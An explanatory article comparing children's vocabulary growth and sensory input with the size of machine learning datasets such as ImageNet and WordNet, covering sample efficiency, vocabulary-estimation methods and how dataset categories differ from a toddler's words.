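# Children's learning as a benchmark for AI: words known, examples seen and the size of machine learning datasets

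## Why do AI researchers compare their systems with children?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task by working through examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers have long compared these programs with children, who start with no words and within a few years can talk about most of what they see. A typical comparison sets a child's vocabulary, or the amount of speech and visual input a child receives, beside the dataset used to train an AI system. People have used such comparisons to argue both that machines need more data and that they make poor use of the data they have.

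The version of this comparison with the greatest practical effect comes from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. In the TED talk *How we're teaching computers to understand pictures*, Li (2015) described a child's eyes as a pair of biological cameras that take one picture about every 200 milliseconds, the average time of an eye movement. By that estimate, a child has seen hundreds of millions of pictures of the real world by age three, which Li called "a lot of training examples."

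At five pictures a second, a child sees 18,000 an hour, 216,000 in a twelve-hour waking day and about 240 million in three years. The arithmetic holds, but it depends on some generous assumptions. Newborns are awake for much less than twelve hours a day. More importantly, the sum counts every eye movement as a new picture. A toddler who stares at a cup for ten seconds contributes fifty images of it from nearly one angle, and anyone assembling a dataset would throw most of them out as duplicates. At one picture a minute, the same three years yield fewer than 800,000. The way eyesight works doesn't determine which count is right, because the eye delivers a continuous stream and the "picture" is a unit borrowed from photography.

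Li used the comparison to change what her colleagues worked on. Early programs for recognising objects relied on descriptions researchers wrote by hand. A cat, for example, had a round face, a chubby body, two pointy ears and a long tail, which didn't fit a cat that had curled up. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that the most popular dataset of the time covered only twenty objects. Li responded with ImageNet, a collection of some 15 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network (a program built from layers of simple connected units) won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Within a year, according to Li and Krishna, almost every AI paper was about neural networks.

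ImageNet succeeded, though the analogy with children behind it is loose. "No one tells a child how to see," Li said in the talk, but people checked each ImageNet photograph and labelled it with the name of the thing in it. A child sees something closer to a continuous film, with occasional remarks from adults. ImageNet's success is good evidence that neural networks benefit from very large collections of labelled pictures, but much weaker evidence about how children learn to see.

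### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine like a child is older than any of these datasets. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) arrived at it while working out how to build a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years to write it, so he looked for a faster method.

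Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He thought an adult mind came from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped the initial state would be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be simple to program. The machine would be taught partly through rewards and punishments, but the amount of information a pupil receives this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so Turing also wanted to teach the machine through language. In one version of the plan, the machine would have good sense organs, and its teachers would point at things and name them to teach it English.

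Turing also assumed that, as a first approximation, educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. In 2015 Li made a somewhat similar argument, that an algorithm should be given the kind of data a child gets, and as much of it. Language models, which produce text by predicting how it continues, have since been trained on far more words than a child encounters, and much of the current interest in children comes from that difference.

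BabyLM is a competition for language models trained on the kinds and amounts of data that people learn from. Its engineering motive is that training techniques that work on little text might also improve large models or help with languages in which little text exists. It also has a scientific motive, because a model that learned from only as much language as a child receives could be a more plausible model of how people learn language. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which has a new multilingual track.

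### Training, labels and pretraining

A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The object-recognition network that Li described in 2015 had 140 million of them. Before training, the parameters typically hold random values, so the model's answers are useless. In each training step, the model receives an example, such as a photograph, and produces an answer. The training procedure compares that answer with the right one, calculates in which direction each parameter would have to move to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. The answers improve over millions of these steps.

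A label is the right answer attached to an example. For instance, somebody might label a photograph of a dog "German shepherd" so that it can be used in training. Researchers test a model on labelled photographs that they kept out of training, because it could do well on familiar pictures simply by memorising them.

Labels are expensive, and much of modern AI is trained without them. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the alternative, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own input. With text, the model predicts the hidden next word and is then shown it, so nobody has to write the answers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, points out that this works well for language because the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and LeCun found prediction from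 video far harder to get working.

This kind of prediction is usually used for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks with much less data. Models can also be pretrained on labelled pictures, and for years ImageNet was the usual choice. Li and Krishna compare the benefit of pretraining to that of knowing French before starting Spanish. A pretrained model may need only a few examples of a new task, just as a French speaker needs fewer Spanish lessons, but counting only those examples or lessons leaves out the earlier learning.

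Text is also complicated to compare because people count it in different units. The sentence "the dog saw the cat" contains five running words, which include every occurrence of a word, but only four word types, because "the" is counted once. A child's vocabulary is counted in types, while the speech a child hears in a day is counted in running words. The second number is far larger because the same few hundred words keep coming back. Developers of language models count in tokens, the units into which their software cuts text. A common word is usually one token and a rare one may be several, so a text normally has somewhat more tokens than running words. That difference is too small to matter when two quantities differ by a factor of a thousand, but confusing types with running words can produce an error of that size by itself.

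### Sample efficiency

Much of the argument about children and machines is about sample efficiency: how little data a learner needs. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes it as the amount of data a learner must see in a given domain to operate "fluently and competently" there. The podcaster's wording already contains two conditions, a domain and a standard of competence. A usable definition needs one more, the point from which the learner starts. Written out:

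*n*(*T*, *L*, *S*) = the smallest number of examples with which a learner that starts from state *S* reaches level *L* on task *T*.

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given level at a task. Saying that a child is a hundred times as sample-efficient as a model means that the model needs a hundred times as many examples to reach the same level at the same task. The ratio has no definite value unless the task, the level and both learners' starting points are specified. It can also be infinite, if one of the learners never reaches the level.

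Researchers have found the same dependence when comparing one machine with another. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a large language model's "equivalent sample size" as the smallest amount of data from a particular domain that a conventional algorithm would have to train on to match the language model's predictive accuracy. The result varies with the conventional algorithm, the language model, the wording of the prompts and the prediction problem, so a language model has no single equivalent sample size.

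Some people still express the gap between human and machine learning as a single number. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that learn more as people do, and that, by the company's estimate, today's models need between 100,000 and a million times as much data as people do. Patel shows the calculation behind similar figures. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dividing 20 trillion by 200 million gives 100,000, and dividing 200 trillion by the same number gives 1,000,000.

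That division compares two inputs. It gives a ratio of sample efficiency only if the eighteen-year-old and the model have reached the same level on the same task, and they have not. The model can discuss more law and chemistry, in more languages, than any school-leaver, but a school-leaver can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Patel argues more convincingly that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, whereas developers still give a pretrained model huge numbers of expert examples for each new kind of work. That comparison at least concerns a specific task, although the level reached and the number of examples would still need to be measured.

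*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and a GPT model learn from a few examples in a small task called the number game. Players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong to it. The study compared both sets of judgements with those of a Bayesian model, a statistical procedure that weighs the possible concepts against the examples. People's judgements were about as close to the Bayesian model after one example as after several. GPT's were further off after one example and about as close as people's after four. By this measure, people needed one example and GPT about four, a gap far smaller than a factor of a million. Both had also learned a great deal beforehand, people over their whole lives and GPT during pretraining.

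How much the starting point can matter is clear from another of Patel's examples. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Anyone who thinks the teenager's earlier experience of moving objects should count as well has to add some sixteen years, or about 93,000 waking hours. The driver and the skill are unchanged, and the bill has grown more than four thousandfold. (Patel maintains that self-driving cars have needed vastly more data even than that.)

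Researchers also disagree about whether to start counting a child's training at birth. Turing compared the child's brain to a nearly blank notebook. But in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that humans are intelligent from the start, whereas today's AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart. If evolution built in that early intelligence, part of the child's training took place before the child existed. Patel replies that the genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to store the parameters of a pretrained model. That limits how much detailed knowledge a child could inherit, but it does not show that a newborn and an untrained network start from the same point.

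### Three quantities in one comparison

In Li's various accounts of ImageNet, the comparison with children readily shifts from one quantity to another. In the TED talk, the quantity is the hundreds of millions of pictures a child has seen. In a later interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2025), Li credited the idea to the psychologist Irving Biederman's work on how many visual objects young children learn, which is a count of things known. Li and Krishna give the same kind of count, estimating that a typical six-year-old has seen about 3,000 distinct objects and has learned enough distinguishing features to help tell apart 30,000 further categories. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, describes Li's hypothesis in terms of examples per category. A vision system, like a child, would have to see many instances of a category, perhaps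 a thousand German shepherds, before it could classify one at a glance.

At Li's rate, a six-year-old has taken in about 470 million pictures, an average of nearly 160,000 for each of the 3,000 objects the child knows. That average covers all the pictures available, including any the child didn't need. The child may have learned "giraffe" from one picture book and kept seeing the kitchen table for years after learning all there was to learn about it. Finding out how many examples an object requires takes experiments in which researchers control the examples.

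How much data people take in depends on what counts as data. Counting only words, the adult in Patel's comparison has taken in up to a million times less than a leading model. When sight and the other senses are included, Patel puts a person's intake by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which shrinks the gap to roughly a thousandfold. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a calculation by LeCun that eliminates the gap with the largest language models. He calculates that a four-year-old has already received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through vision, as much as all the text on the internet.

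Each quantity requires different evidence, so the following sections cover them in turn: the words and kinds of object a child knows, what a child hears and sees, and how many examples a child needs to learn a single word.

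## How many words does a child know?

How many words a child or an adult knows depends heavily on what counts as a word. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 lemmas, which correspond to 11,100 word families or about 71,400 different word forms.

A word family is a base word and all the words built from it, so "help", "helpful" and "helplessly" belong to one family. A lemma is a dictionary headword that covers only its own inflected forms. "Helpful" and "helplessly" are separate lemmas, but "helps" and "helped" belong to "help". Counting every inflected form separately gives a total about 1.7 times the number of lemmas. None of the three counts includes the names of people or places.

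These figures also all count receptive vocabulary, the words a person understands. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that productive vocabulary, the words a person can use, is less than half as large. A comparison between "the number of words a person knows" and a machine's dataset can therefore be off by a factor of six or more if it uses the wrong unit.

### Checklists for toddlers

Until a child is about two and a half, researchers can list the words the child might know and ask the parents. The lists they use most are the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories. The form for ages 8 to 16 months has 396 words, and parents mark which ones the child understands and which the child also says. The form for 16 to 30 months has 680 words and covers only speech, because by that age parents can no longer keep track of everything the child understands. In *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative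 Development Inventories*, Marchman and Dale (2023) explain that parents are a good source because they have watched the child for many hours in many settings, whereas a clinician has one short visit.

Bates, Dale and Thal (1995), in *Individual Differences and Their Implications for Theories of Language Development*, report the results for 1,803 American children. The median child understood 17 of the listed words at 8 months and 169 at 16 months. The median child said no words at 8 months, 6 at 12 months, 40 at 16 months and 573 at 30 months.

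Few children are close to these medians. At 16 months, the most talkative tenth said at least 154 words and the least talkative tenth said none. At 24 months, the average was 312 words, and roughly the middle 80% of children said between 89 and 534. Some children who understood more than 200 words did not say any.

Part of this spread arises because some parents take any sign of attention for understanding. Bates and colleagues cite an experiment that checked parents' reports against recordings of brain activity in ten-month-olds. Familiar and unfamiliar words produced different responses in the babies whose parents said they understood common words, but not in the others. The parents had noticed a real difference between the babies, though the recordings show only that the babies recognised the words, not that they knew what the words meant.

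Researchers now pool completed checklists in Wordbank, an open database introduced by Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2016). The checklist has been adapted for more than sixty languages. Each version has its own words, so scores are hard to compare across languages.

Children's vocabularies also vary widely in the larger collections. In *Explaining individual differences in children's vocabulary growth*, Rowland, Jones and colleagues (2026) plot Wordbank results for nearly 5,000 American children. At 30 months, some say every word on the list and others say fewer than 50. *Neighbourhood Density and Word Production* gives a range of 0 to 517 words for 442 children aged 18 months, with a median of 84.

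Wordbank overrepresents highly educated parents. In *How Many Words Should Kids Say?*, Oster uses figures reweighted to correct for this and finds a median of about 36 words or gestures at 16 months. That is close to the 40 words in the original study, so the choice of families doesn't seem to have distorted the median much at that age.

The length of the list is a bigger problem. A child who says all 680 words may also say others that the form doesn't count. Frank and colleagues warn that the checklists probably understate children's vocabularies substantially, especially at older ages. The median of 573 words at 30 months is therefore a minimum for a typical child.

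### Sampling a dictionary

No parent could tick off all the words a ten-year-old knows. Researchers instead test a sample of words and scale up the result, much as pollsters do with voters. They choose a dictionary, decide which of its entries count as words, draw some of those entries at random and test whether the child knows them. If the dictionary has *N* entries and the child knows *k* of the *n* words in the sample, then:

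estimated vocabulary = *N* × *k*/*n*

Suppose a child knows 20 of 500 words sampled at random from a dictionary with 250,000 entries. That is 4%, and 4% of 250,000 is 10,000 words. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *N* is the number of entries, *n* is the number of words sampled and *p* is the share the child knows. Here it is about 2,200 words. Two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range from about 5,600 to 14,400 words, which is wide for a test of 500 words.

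Guessing can distort the estimate more than chance variation in which words are sampled. Each word in this sample stands for 500 in the dictionary, so if the child wrongly claims to know 2% of the 480 unfamiliar words, the estimate rises by nearly 5,000.

A smaller dictionary narrows the margin of error but may leave out words the child knows. If a school dictionary with 20,000 entries contains 6,000 of this child's 10,000 words, the child should know about 150 words in a sample of 500. That gives an estimate of 6,000 words with a standard error of only about 400, which looks much more exact but is 4,000 words too low. In *How many words do children know?*, Segbers and Schroeder repeat the linguist Paul Nation's advice that the dictionary must contain more words than the person could possibly know.

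The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a word. If 12 of the child's 20 words are compounds or derived words, such as "flowerpot" or "sadness", and the researcher counts only base words, 8 are left, and the estimate from the large dictionary drops from 10,000 to 4,000.

Brysbaert and colleagues collect earlier studies of university students in which these choices had even larger effects. In 1946 Hartmann took 50 words, one from every fortieth page, from an unabridged Webster's dictionary with 400,000 entries. The 106 undergraduates tested could explain an average of 26.9 of them, so Hartmann estimated that they knew 215,000 words. That total included names, inflected forms and compounds. Picking words by their position on the page also favours common words, because their entries take up more space.

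In 1990 Goulden, Nation and Read reduced a later edition of the dictionary to 54,000 base words. They asked 20 graduates which words in a sample they knew, and the answers gave an average estimate of 17,200. Milton and Treffers-Daller later used the same words but asked students for a synonym or an explanation, and the average fell to 9,800. The highest of these estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, and it's hard to believe the students differed by anything like that much.

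### School-age children and adults

In *Vocabulary Development* (1993), Anglin tested elementary school children on 196 words. According to Segbers and Schroeder, the results showed that the children knew about 10,000 words in first grade, 20,000 in third grade and 40,000 in fifth. A 1941 study using an older version of the method gave 21,000, 38,000 and 43,000 for the same grades. The two studies roughly agree for fifth grade but differ by a factor of two for first grade, the age at which people most often compare children with machines.

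Anglin also found that older children had worked out a larger share of the complex words they knew by analysing their parts. A ten-year-old who knows "sad" and has met "-ness" in other words can explain "sadness" without ever having learned it. The total number of words a child knows is therefore a poor guide to how many separate things the child had to learn. This is a serious problem for estimating examples per word by dividing a child's experience by the child's vocabulary, because a word like "sadness" may have needed no examples of its own.

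Nagy and Anderson (1984), in *How Many Words are There in Printed School English?*, estimated that school reading material contains about 88,500 distinct words, far too many for teachers to cover one at a time. They also estimated that each word a child learns lets the child understand one to three more related words, depending on how well the child uses context and word parts.

Segbers and Schroeder scaled up their own test differently, starting with the 117,000 lemmas in a collection of 500 German children's books. A computer drew 70,000 imaginary vocabularies of known sizes from these lemmas, with common words more likely to be included. The researchers then calculated how someone with each vocabulary would score on their test, and used the results to convert real scores into vocabulary sizes. For 471 schoolchildren and 30 young adults, the estimated average vocabulary ranged from 5,900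 lemmas in first grade to 73,000 for the adults.

The figure of 42,000 lemmas for American 20-year-olds comes from an online test that more than 220,000 people took. Brysbaert and colleagues compiled a list of 61,800 lemmas and showed each person 67 of them, mixed with 33 invented words. To correct for guessing, they subtracted the share of invented words a person claimed to know from the share of real ones. Someone who claimed to know 50 real words and one invented word would score 75% minus 3%, or about 72%. The median 20-year-old scored 68%, or about 42,000 lemmas, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 27,100 and 51,700 lemmas. People may claim to know a word they have only seen before, so the researchers treat their figures as upper estimates.

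The totals in such studies rise with the length of the word list. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* reports that 18-year-olds knew about 56% of its list. Young adults knew 68% of the 61,800 English lemmas and the equivalent of 62% of the 117,000 German ones. These shares are fairly similar, but the totals are about 22,000, 42,000 and 73,000. Some of the difference is real, since German writes many compounds as single words. Brysbaert and colleagues also expect a longer English list to add little, because most of the missing words are specialist terms. Even so, comparisons with machines usually don't mention that the 42,000 figure counts only words from a particular list.

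Counts of word families have a similar problem. Nation and Waring (1997), in *Vocabulary size, text coverage and word lists*, estimate that a five-year-old knows 4,000 to 5,000 families and adds about 1,000 a year, to reach roughly 20,000 by the end of university. Nobody could have scored that high on the American test, because its whole list contains only 18,269 families. Moore and ten Bosch, in *Modelling Vocabulary Growth from Birth to Young Adulthood*, convert 20,000 families into about 60,000 words by age 18, citing the linguist Jean Aitchison. (A later work by Aitchison, which Segbers and Schroeder cite, puts the adult total at about 50,000.)

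The table sets the main estimates side by side. The checklist figures are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Age | Estimate | Unit | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 17 | checklist words | receptive | Bates and colleagues |
| 12 months | 6 | checklist words | productive | Bates and colleagues |
| 16 months | 169 | checklist words | receptive | Bates and colleagues |
| 16 months | 40 | checklist words | productive | Bates and colleagues |
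| 18 months | 84 | checklist words | productive | *Neighbourhood Density and Word Production* |
| 24 months | 312 (mean) | checklist words | productive | Bates and colleagues |
| 30 months | 573 (maximum 680) | checklist words | productive | Bates and colleagues |
| 5 years | 4,000–5,000 | word families | receptive | Nation and Waring |
| First grade | 5,900 | German lemmas | receptive | Segbers and Schroeder |
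| First grade | 10,000 | dictionary entries | receptive | Anglin, via Segbers and Schroeder |
| Third grade | 20,000 | dictionary entries | receptive | Anglin, via Segbers and Schroeder |
| Fifth grade | 40,000 | dictionary entries | receptive | Anglin, via Segbers and Schroeder |
| 18 years | 60,000 | words, converted from families | receptive | Moore and ten Bosch, citing Aitchison |
| 20 years | 11,100 | word families | receptive | Brysbaert and colleagues |
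| 20 years | 42,000 | lemmas | receptive | Brysbaert and colleagues |
| 18–25 years | 73,000 | German lemmas | receptive | Segbers and Schroeder |
| 60 years | 48,200 | lemmas | receptive | Brysbaert and colleagues |

The estimates in the column can't be read as a growth curve because they count different things. The fifth-graders appear to know nearly as many words as the 20-year-olds, but their estimate counts dictionary entries, while the estimate for the 20-year-olds counts lemmas from a shorter, more selective list.

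### Words per day

People often turn these totals into a daily rate. Counted from the first birthday, 60,000 words by age 18 is about 10 a day, and 42,000 lemmas by age 20 is about 6. The rate depends on the unit counted. Brysbaert and colleagues calculate that a person who knows 11,100 word families at 20 has learned 1.7 families a day since the age of two, or nearly 11 word forms a day.

The rate of word learning changes with age, so an average like this is a poor guide to any particular age. Between 12 and 16 months, the median child on the American checklists starts to say 34 new words, or about one every three and a half days. According to Anglin's totals, children gain about 14 words a day between first and third grade and 27 a day between third and fifth. Adults learn words more slowly. The difference between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds on the American test works out to about one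 new lemma every two days.

Moore and ten Bosch compared several growth curves with the checklist data. One was a straight line of 200 words a month, which would give a two-year-old 4,800 words, about fifteen times the checklist average. A much better fit came from the Gompertz curve, which biologists use for the growth of tissue:

*v*(*t*) = *V* × exp(*a* × exp(*rt*))

Here *v*(*t*) is the vocabulary at age *t* and *V* is its final size, which the researchers set at 40,000. The constants *a* and *r*, both negative, determine when growth starts and how fast it is. The curve rises slowly, steepens and then levels off. In the fitted curve, productive vocabulary grows by about 45 words a month at 23 months, and growth peaks at age five at about 700 words a month, or 23 a day.

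The evidence for that peak is much weaker than for the early part of the curve, because the checklist data stop at 30 months. For later ages, Moore and ten Bosch assumed vocabularies of 14,000 words at age five and 40,000 at sixteen, taken from earlier estimates like those in the table. No one directly observed five-year-olds learning 23 words a day, and Anglin's figures put the fastest growth several years later.

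The rate also depends on the age at which learning starts. In *Disentangling the roles of age and knowledge in early language acquisition*, Coffey and Snedeker (2024) note that preschoolers adopted from abroad pick up English words far faster than infants learning their first language. A single figure for words per day doesn't show this difference, or what the older children learned before they were exposed to English.

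### A language model's "vocabulary size"

Developers also publish a "vocabulary size" for their language models, but it counts tokens rather than words, so it isn't directly comparable to a person's vocabulary even when the numbers are similar. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while a 20-year-old knows 42,000 lemmas.

GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its developers started with 256 basic symbols, which can spell out any text. A program then found the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurred together most often in a large body of text, joined them into a new symbol, and repeated the search until it had added 50,000 tokens. One extra token marks the end of a document. The procedure uses only the frequency of letter sequences, so it assigns them no meaning.

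Many of the resulting tokens are punctuation marks or word fragments such as "ing", and the same word can have different tokens depending on whether it starts with a capital letter or follows a space. But a model can also learn to use a word that has no token of its own, by processing it as a sequence of pieces. The number of tokens could therefore be far above or far below the number of words a model knows.

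A child's vocabulary grows as the child learns, but a language model's vocabulary size is normally set before training, when developers fix the tokenizer. A model with random parameters, which can't use a single word correctly, has the same vocabulary size as it will have after training on trillions of tokens.

To compare a language model's vocabulary with a child's, researchers would have to give the model a test like those for schoolchildren. They would choose a dictionary, decide what counts as one word, sample the entries and check whether the model can explain them. They would also need to include invented words, since a language model can write a convincing definition of a word that doesn't exist.

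## How do a child's words compare with WordNet and ImageNet?

An image dataset also has a kind of vocabulary, its list of categories. ImageNet has 21,841 categories, and the contest that made it famous used 1,000. The median American child says 573 of the words on the checklist at 30 months, which is 57% of the contest's total but less than 3% of ImageNet's. If Anglin's estimate of 10,000 words by first grade is right, the child then knows ten times as many words as the contest had categories, but less than half as many as ImageNet has. These ratios are a poor guide to what children and machines can recognise, because the lists divide up the world differently.

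### WordNet

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, an English dictionary made for computer programs. WordNet groups words into synsets, which are sets of words that share one meaning, such as "car", "auto" and "automobile". A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets, so "bank" appears in one for the side of a river and in another for the financial institution.

Links between the synsets record how their meanings are related. For nouns, the most important link is "is a kind of". A program that follows these links up from "husky" passes through "working dog", "dog", "canine" and "carnivore" on the way to "mammal", so it can conclude that a husky is a mammal even though nobody entered that fact.

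WordNet 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, according to its *wnstats* documentation. Of these, 82,115 are for nouns, 18,156 for adjectives, 13,767 for verbs and 3,621 for adverbs. A successor, the Open English Wordnet, is slightly larger, with 120,630 synsets in its 2024 edition, according to Ecosyste.ms. Both totals include many proper nouns, such as names of people and places, which the 2025 edition of the Open English Wordnet moved into a separate resource.

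### Biederman's estimate and the plan for ImageNet

Li's plan for ImageNet drew partly on Irving Biederman's 1987 estimate that people can recognise about 3,000 categories at the level at which they first name a thing, and perhaps 30,000 in all. *How Many Categories Can you Recognize?* (2006), the abstract of a lecture that proposed a more direct method, explains that the estimate came from counting words in a dictionary.

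Dictionary words are an imperfect stand-in for visual categories. Many people know the words "elm" and "beech" but can't tell the trees apart, and most can recognise the plastic tip of a shoelace without knowing its name. Like vocabulary estimates, the count also depends on which dictionary is used, and a dictionary doesn't show the age at which people learn its words. Li and Krishna give the same two figures for a six-year-old, but testing six-year-olds would be a much better way to find out what they recognise.

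An early plan for ImageNet called for 40,000 categories, somewhat more than Biederman's larger figure, with 10,000 photographs in each, or 400 million in total. If people checked each photograph three times, at two a second, the work would take 19 years without a break.

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 photographs per synset for most of WordNet's noun synsets, or about 50 million in total. To find them, a program sent the words in each synset to several image search engines. It also added words from broader synsets, so that "whippet" became "whippet dog", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches produced more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

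Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then read the definition of each synset, with a link to Wikipedia, and marked the photographs that matched it. Several people voted on each photograph, and the number of votes required depended on the category. After two votes in favour and none against, a picture was 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. A separate group checked 80 synsets and found that 99.7% of the labels were right.

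In the 2009 paper, ImageNet had 3.2 million photographs in 5,247 synsets. The figures people usually quote are from August 2014 and appear in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). By then ImageNet had 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 synsets, an average of 650 each. It covered about a quarter of WordNet's noun synsets and held less than 4% of the 400 million photographs in the early plan.

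The number of photographs per synset varied widely around this average. In 2009, more than half of the synsets had over 500 photographs, but about a fifth had very few. Some of these were for rare things, and others were for categories that are hard to show in a photograph, such as "two-year-old horse".

### The 1,000-category challenge

A network described as "trained on ImageNet" was often trained on only the part used in the annual contest. From 2012, this part had 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 in each. The organisers kept another 50 photographs per category for checking progress and 100 for the final test.

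The organizers of the ImageNet contest didn't choose its categories to represent what people know. For the first contest, in 2010, they drew synsets at random and removed the most obscure. The following year they replaced 321 of them, partly because contestants now had to mark where an object was, which is hard for a category like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The list has contained 120 breeds since then.

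The ImageNet contest's list of categories does not contain "dog". The organisers allowed no category to include another, so listing individual breeds meant leaving out the general category. This rule makes sense for a contest in which each photograph has one right answer, but it removes the word a toddler would use.

A person who had practised on the categories got about 5% of the contest's test photographs wrong. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among five guesses. Networks first made fewer errors than that in 2015, a milestone that is now mainly of historical interest. The human score depended on knowledge as well as eyesight, because the categories included dog breeds that most people have never learned.

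### The level at which people name things

The contest skipped the level of categories such as "chair" and "car", which Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called basic in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. Basic categories are the broadest ones whose members still share many features, have similar outlines and are used with similar movements. For example, people sit down on almost any chair in the same way, but they use different kinds of furniture in different ways.

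Rosch and colleagues explained the special status of this level with a measure called cue validity. The validity of a feature *f* as a cue to a category *C* is the probability that a thing with that feature belongs to the category. Adding up the values for all the category's features gives the validity of the category as a whole:

*V*(*C*) = Σ *P*(*C* | *f*)

The total is low for "furniture" because tables, lamps and chairs have few features in common. Kitchen chairs have plenty, but most of those features are equally typical of other chairs, so each one is weak evidence for a kitchen chair in particular. "Chair" scores higher than either. (The total can exceed 1, so it isn't itself a probability.)

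Rosch and colleagues found that children sort and name things by basic category before they do so at other levels. In a 1982 study by Mervis and Crisafi, children sorted basic categories almost perfectly from age two and a half but didn't manage narrower ones until five and a half. The adults paid to label ImageNet's photographs also had more trouble with categories that weren't basic, though less than the children did. In a 2009 poster, the ImageNet team measured how split the votes on each photograph were and found that people tended to agree most on basic categories.

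Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, counted the basic categories in the challenge set. They asked online workers which of its 1,000 categories and the 860 broader ones above them in WordNet were basic. After settling some disagreements by hand, they had 308 basic categories.

Other researchers might have reached a somewhat different number, because the basic level isn't always obvious. Rosch and colleagues listed "sparrow" and "trout" as basic when planning their first experiments, whereas Deng and colleagues give "bird" as their example of a basic category and "sparrow" as a narrower one. But no reasonable choice would bring the total close to 1,000.

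The number of training examples per category changes even more. No dog breed in the challenge set has more than 1,300 photographs, but in Wang and Cottrell's version "dog" has 147,873, more than a tenth of the whole set, while "hatchet" has 891. A network trained on this same dataset could therefore be said to have received either about a thousand or about 150,000 labelled pictures before it could recognise a dog.

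Wang and Cottrell also tested whether a network benefits from learning categories in the order that children do. They trained one network on the 308 basic categories and then on all 1,000. Its top five guesses included the right answer for 82.1% of the photographs, compared with 80.1% for a network trained only on the 1,000. Much of that gain came from the additional training, because a network that trained for the same extra time on the 1,000 categories reached 81.2%.

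### A toddler's words against the list

With the breeds merged, the challenge set has 308 basic categories. Of the 680 words on the toddler checklist, 312 name animals, vehicles, toys, food, clothes, body parts, household things, rooms and things found outdoors. The closeness of the two totals is a coincidence, and the lists overlap only in part, but comparing them is a better guide to the relative size of a toddler's vocabulary than dividing 573 by 1,000 or by 21,841.

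More than half of the words on the checklist cannot have counterparts in a set of object categories. They include 103 action words, such as "eat" and "jump", and 63 descriptive words, along with pronouns, prepositions, greetings and animal noises. ImageNet draws on WordNet's nouns, so a photograph of somebody jumping would be labelled with a thing in it.

The checklist's vehicles section has fourteen entries, which is short enough to compare word by word. The entries are all nouns for things that are easy to photograph.

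| Match in the challenge set | Words on the checklist | Examples of challenge categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | firetruck, tractor, tricycle | fire engine, tractor, tricycle |
| Narrower categories only | airplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorcycle, sled, train, truck | airliner, mountain bike, canoe, school bus, sports car, moped, dogsled, bullet train, garbage truck |
| No category | helicopter, stroller | none |

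Three of the fourteen words (21%) have their own category in the set. The total rises to twelve (86%) if a word also counts when the set contains a particular kind of the thing. Both figures are valid, because a network trained on the set has seen plenty of cars, but its training never required it to treat a taxi and a jeep as the same kind of thing, as a child must to use the word "car" properly. The set also includes categories that a child may never have heard of, such as bullet trains.

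The same organisers produced a list much closer to the child's for a contest in finding every object in a picture. Russakovsky and colleagues chose 200 categories that people could easily identify and label, and merged the species of bird into "bird". Their list has "airplane", "bicycle", "bus", "car", "motorcycle" and "train", with "watercraft" for boats. The full ImageNet also has general categories such as "dog", but it includes specific ones such as "husky" too, so a count of its categories includes the same animals at several levels.

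Even a complete list of noun synsets wouldn't match a child's words one to one. WordNet 3.0 has 15,935 nouns with more than one meaning, and these average 2.79 meanings each. A child who knows "mouse" only as an animal gets credit for the word on a vocabulary checklist but knows just one of its synsets. Conversely, a child who says both "couch" and "sofa" has two words for one synset. A child could therefore know more or fewer synsets than words, and a checklist doesn't record enough to tell which.

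### Datasets built around human categories

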